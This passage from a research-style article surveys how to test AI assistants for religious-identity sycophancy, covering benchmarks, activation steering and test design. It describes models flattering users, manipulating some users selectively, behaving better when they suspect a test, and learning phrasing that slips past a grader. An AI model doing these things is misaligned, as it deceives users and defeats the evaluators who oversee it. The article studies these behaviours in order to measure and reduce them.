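When the researchers removed the part of the activations associated with a cue, the cue had less influence on the recommendations. This often worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. They did not test religion. Someone could repeat the experiment with religious cues and funds instead of films, but the result would show only how much the cue mattered. It might not distinguish a fund left out because it earns interest from one left out because of a guess about the user.

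In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models what they assumed about the user. For personal dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the replies. They also had models score users on nine dimensions, such as whether the user is right and whether they want emotional support. They trained simple detectors to find these assumptions in the models' activations, then used the detectors to make the models less sycophantic.

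Religion wasn't one of the nine dimensions, and the closest was whether the user wants to feel connected to a group or community. But the method would work well for testing which opinions a model assumes a user holds. After the question about the fund, a researcher could ask the model what this user thinks of conventional banks. A confident answer would show that the model can produce a stereotype, but not that the stereotype shaped its advice.

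The gap between what a model represents about an identity and what it uses can be large. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt hardly changed the opinions that a version of the small model Mistral 7B predicted, even though its activations represented the identities quite faithfully. Anyone can ask a commercial assistant what it assumes about a user, as Cheng and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But reading or changing activations requires access to the model's internals, and only the developers of the leading commercial assistants have that access to their models.

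### What existing tests would miss

Pulipaka and colleagues examined two sycophancy tests besides SycEval. SYCON Bench counts how often a model changes sides while a user keeps disagreeing. When they applied its method to 55 conversations in which the user supplied good new evidence, it recorded a change in 25, although changing sides was often the right response. ELEPHANT checks single replies for emotional validation, hedging and acceptance of the user's framing. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for sycophancy caused by stored memories, including replies that flatter an identity in the user's profile.

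| Test | What it scores | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kadous and colleagues | Whether advice fits the user's tradition | A false membership claim attached to faithful advice |
| Wingate and colleagues | Any mention of religion | The difference between a useful fact and "we Muslims" |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Yielding to the user, and coldness, over several turns | "As a Muslim myself" in front of sound advice |
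| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Agreement with claims that deserve a challenge | Blessings in a reply that disagrees |
| SycEval | Changes to a factual answer after a challenge | Any mirroring that leaves the answer alone |
| SYCON Bench | Changes of side during an argument | An opinion the model assumed from its first reply |
| ELEPHANT | Validation, hedging and accepted framing | Whether the speaker falsely claims a faith |
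| *PersistBench* | Sycophancy prompted by memories | Religious register in otherwise independent advice |

Tests for claims of human-like traits come closer to detecting a model's claims to belong to a religion. The labelling instructions in *From Pixels to Personas* would catch "I'm a believer too" but miss a blessing that doesn't include such a claim. They also don't involve comparing responses across users, which would be needed to distinguish a model that mirrors each user's religion from one that professes the same faith to everyone.

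The analysis of the covert Reddit accounts recorded when a comment claimed an identity, but not whether the reader shared it. Averages over all users could also miss selective behaviour. The models in Williams's experiments manipulated only a small minority of users, and an assistant might similarly claim a shared faith only with lonely users.

### Models that suspect a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test, and they may behave better when they notice this. An identity-swap test is easy to recognise because real people rarely mention their religion, a round sum of money and a neatly described fund within three sentences. Kadous and colleagues, for example, put a line about the user's faith in square brackets before every message, which no ordinary user would do.

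If a model stops claiming to share the user's religion (as in "we Muslims") when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate how often it makes such claims to real users. Suppose the model mentions a possible test in 60% of conversations, and makes these claims in 4% of those and 12% of the others. The overall rate is about 7%, but the rate for real users may be closer to 12%. That figure could be too high, because the conversations where the model doesn't mention a test may differ in other ways, such as by containing more religious language. It could also be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

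More realistic test conversations would help. The user could reveal their religion in passing while asking about something else, then ask for advice several messages later. Researchers could show another model a mix of test conversations and real ones that users had agreed to share, and rewrite the test conversations until the model could no longer distinguish the two. The developer could then run the same grader on real conversations. If the rate of mirroring was much higher in these than in the test, among similar users and requests, that would suggest the test had missed something.

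### The cost of penalising religious language

A developer could get a good score by training its assistant to avoid religious language. That would remove "we Muslims", but probably also the warning about *riba*.

Reducing sycophancy can similarly make a model worse in other ways. When Pulipaka and colleagues told eight models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all of them. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, it fell from 64% of the relevant conversations to 7%. But Gemini also more often ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings, doing so in 42% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5.5%. A test that measured only sycophancy would have missed this decline.

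Tests that count warmth as sycophancy can fail to separate justified replies from flattering ones. Researchers wrote 50 pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reply reached a justified conclusion and the other flattered the user. ELEPHANT's validation score marked all 50 justified replies as sycophantic, along with 48 of the flattering ones. Similarly, a test that counted every blessing as manipulation would wrongly flag a prayer that a grieving widow had asked for.

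The harm is at least partly avoidable. A third set of instructions, for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, cut Gemini's sycophancy to 25% and its failures to acknowledge the user to about 1%, although the researchers had tuned the instructions to their own scoring rules. For religion, a developer could set a minimum score for relevant facts, allow the model to return greetings, and penalise only false claims of membership, assumed opinions and unexplained changes in the advice.

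The test could still fail if the developer trained the assistant directly on the grader's scores. The assistant might learn to replace "we Muslims" with a phrase the grader doesn't recognise. For this reason, Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to use their test in training.
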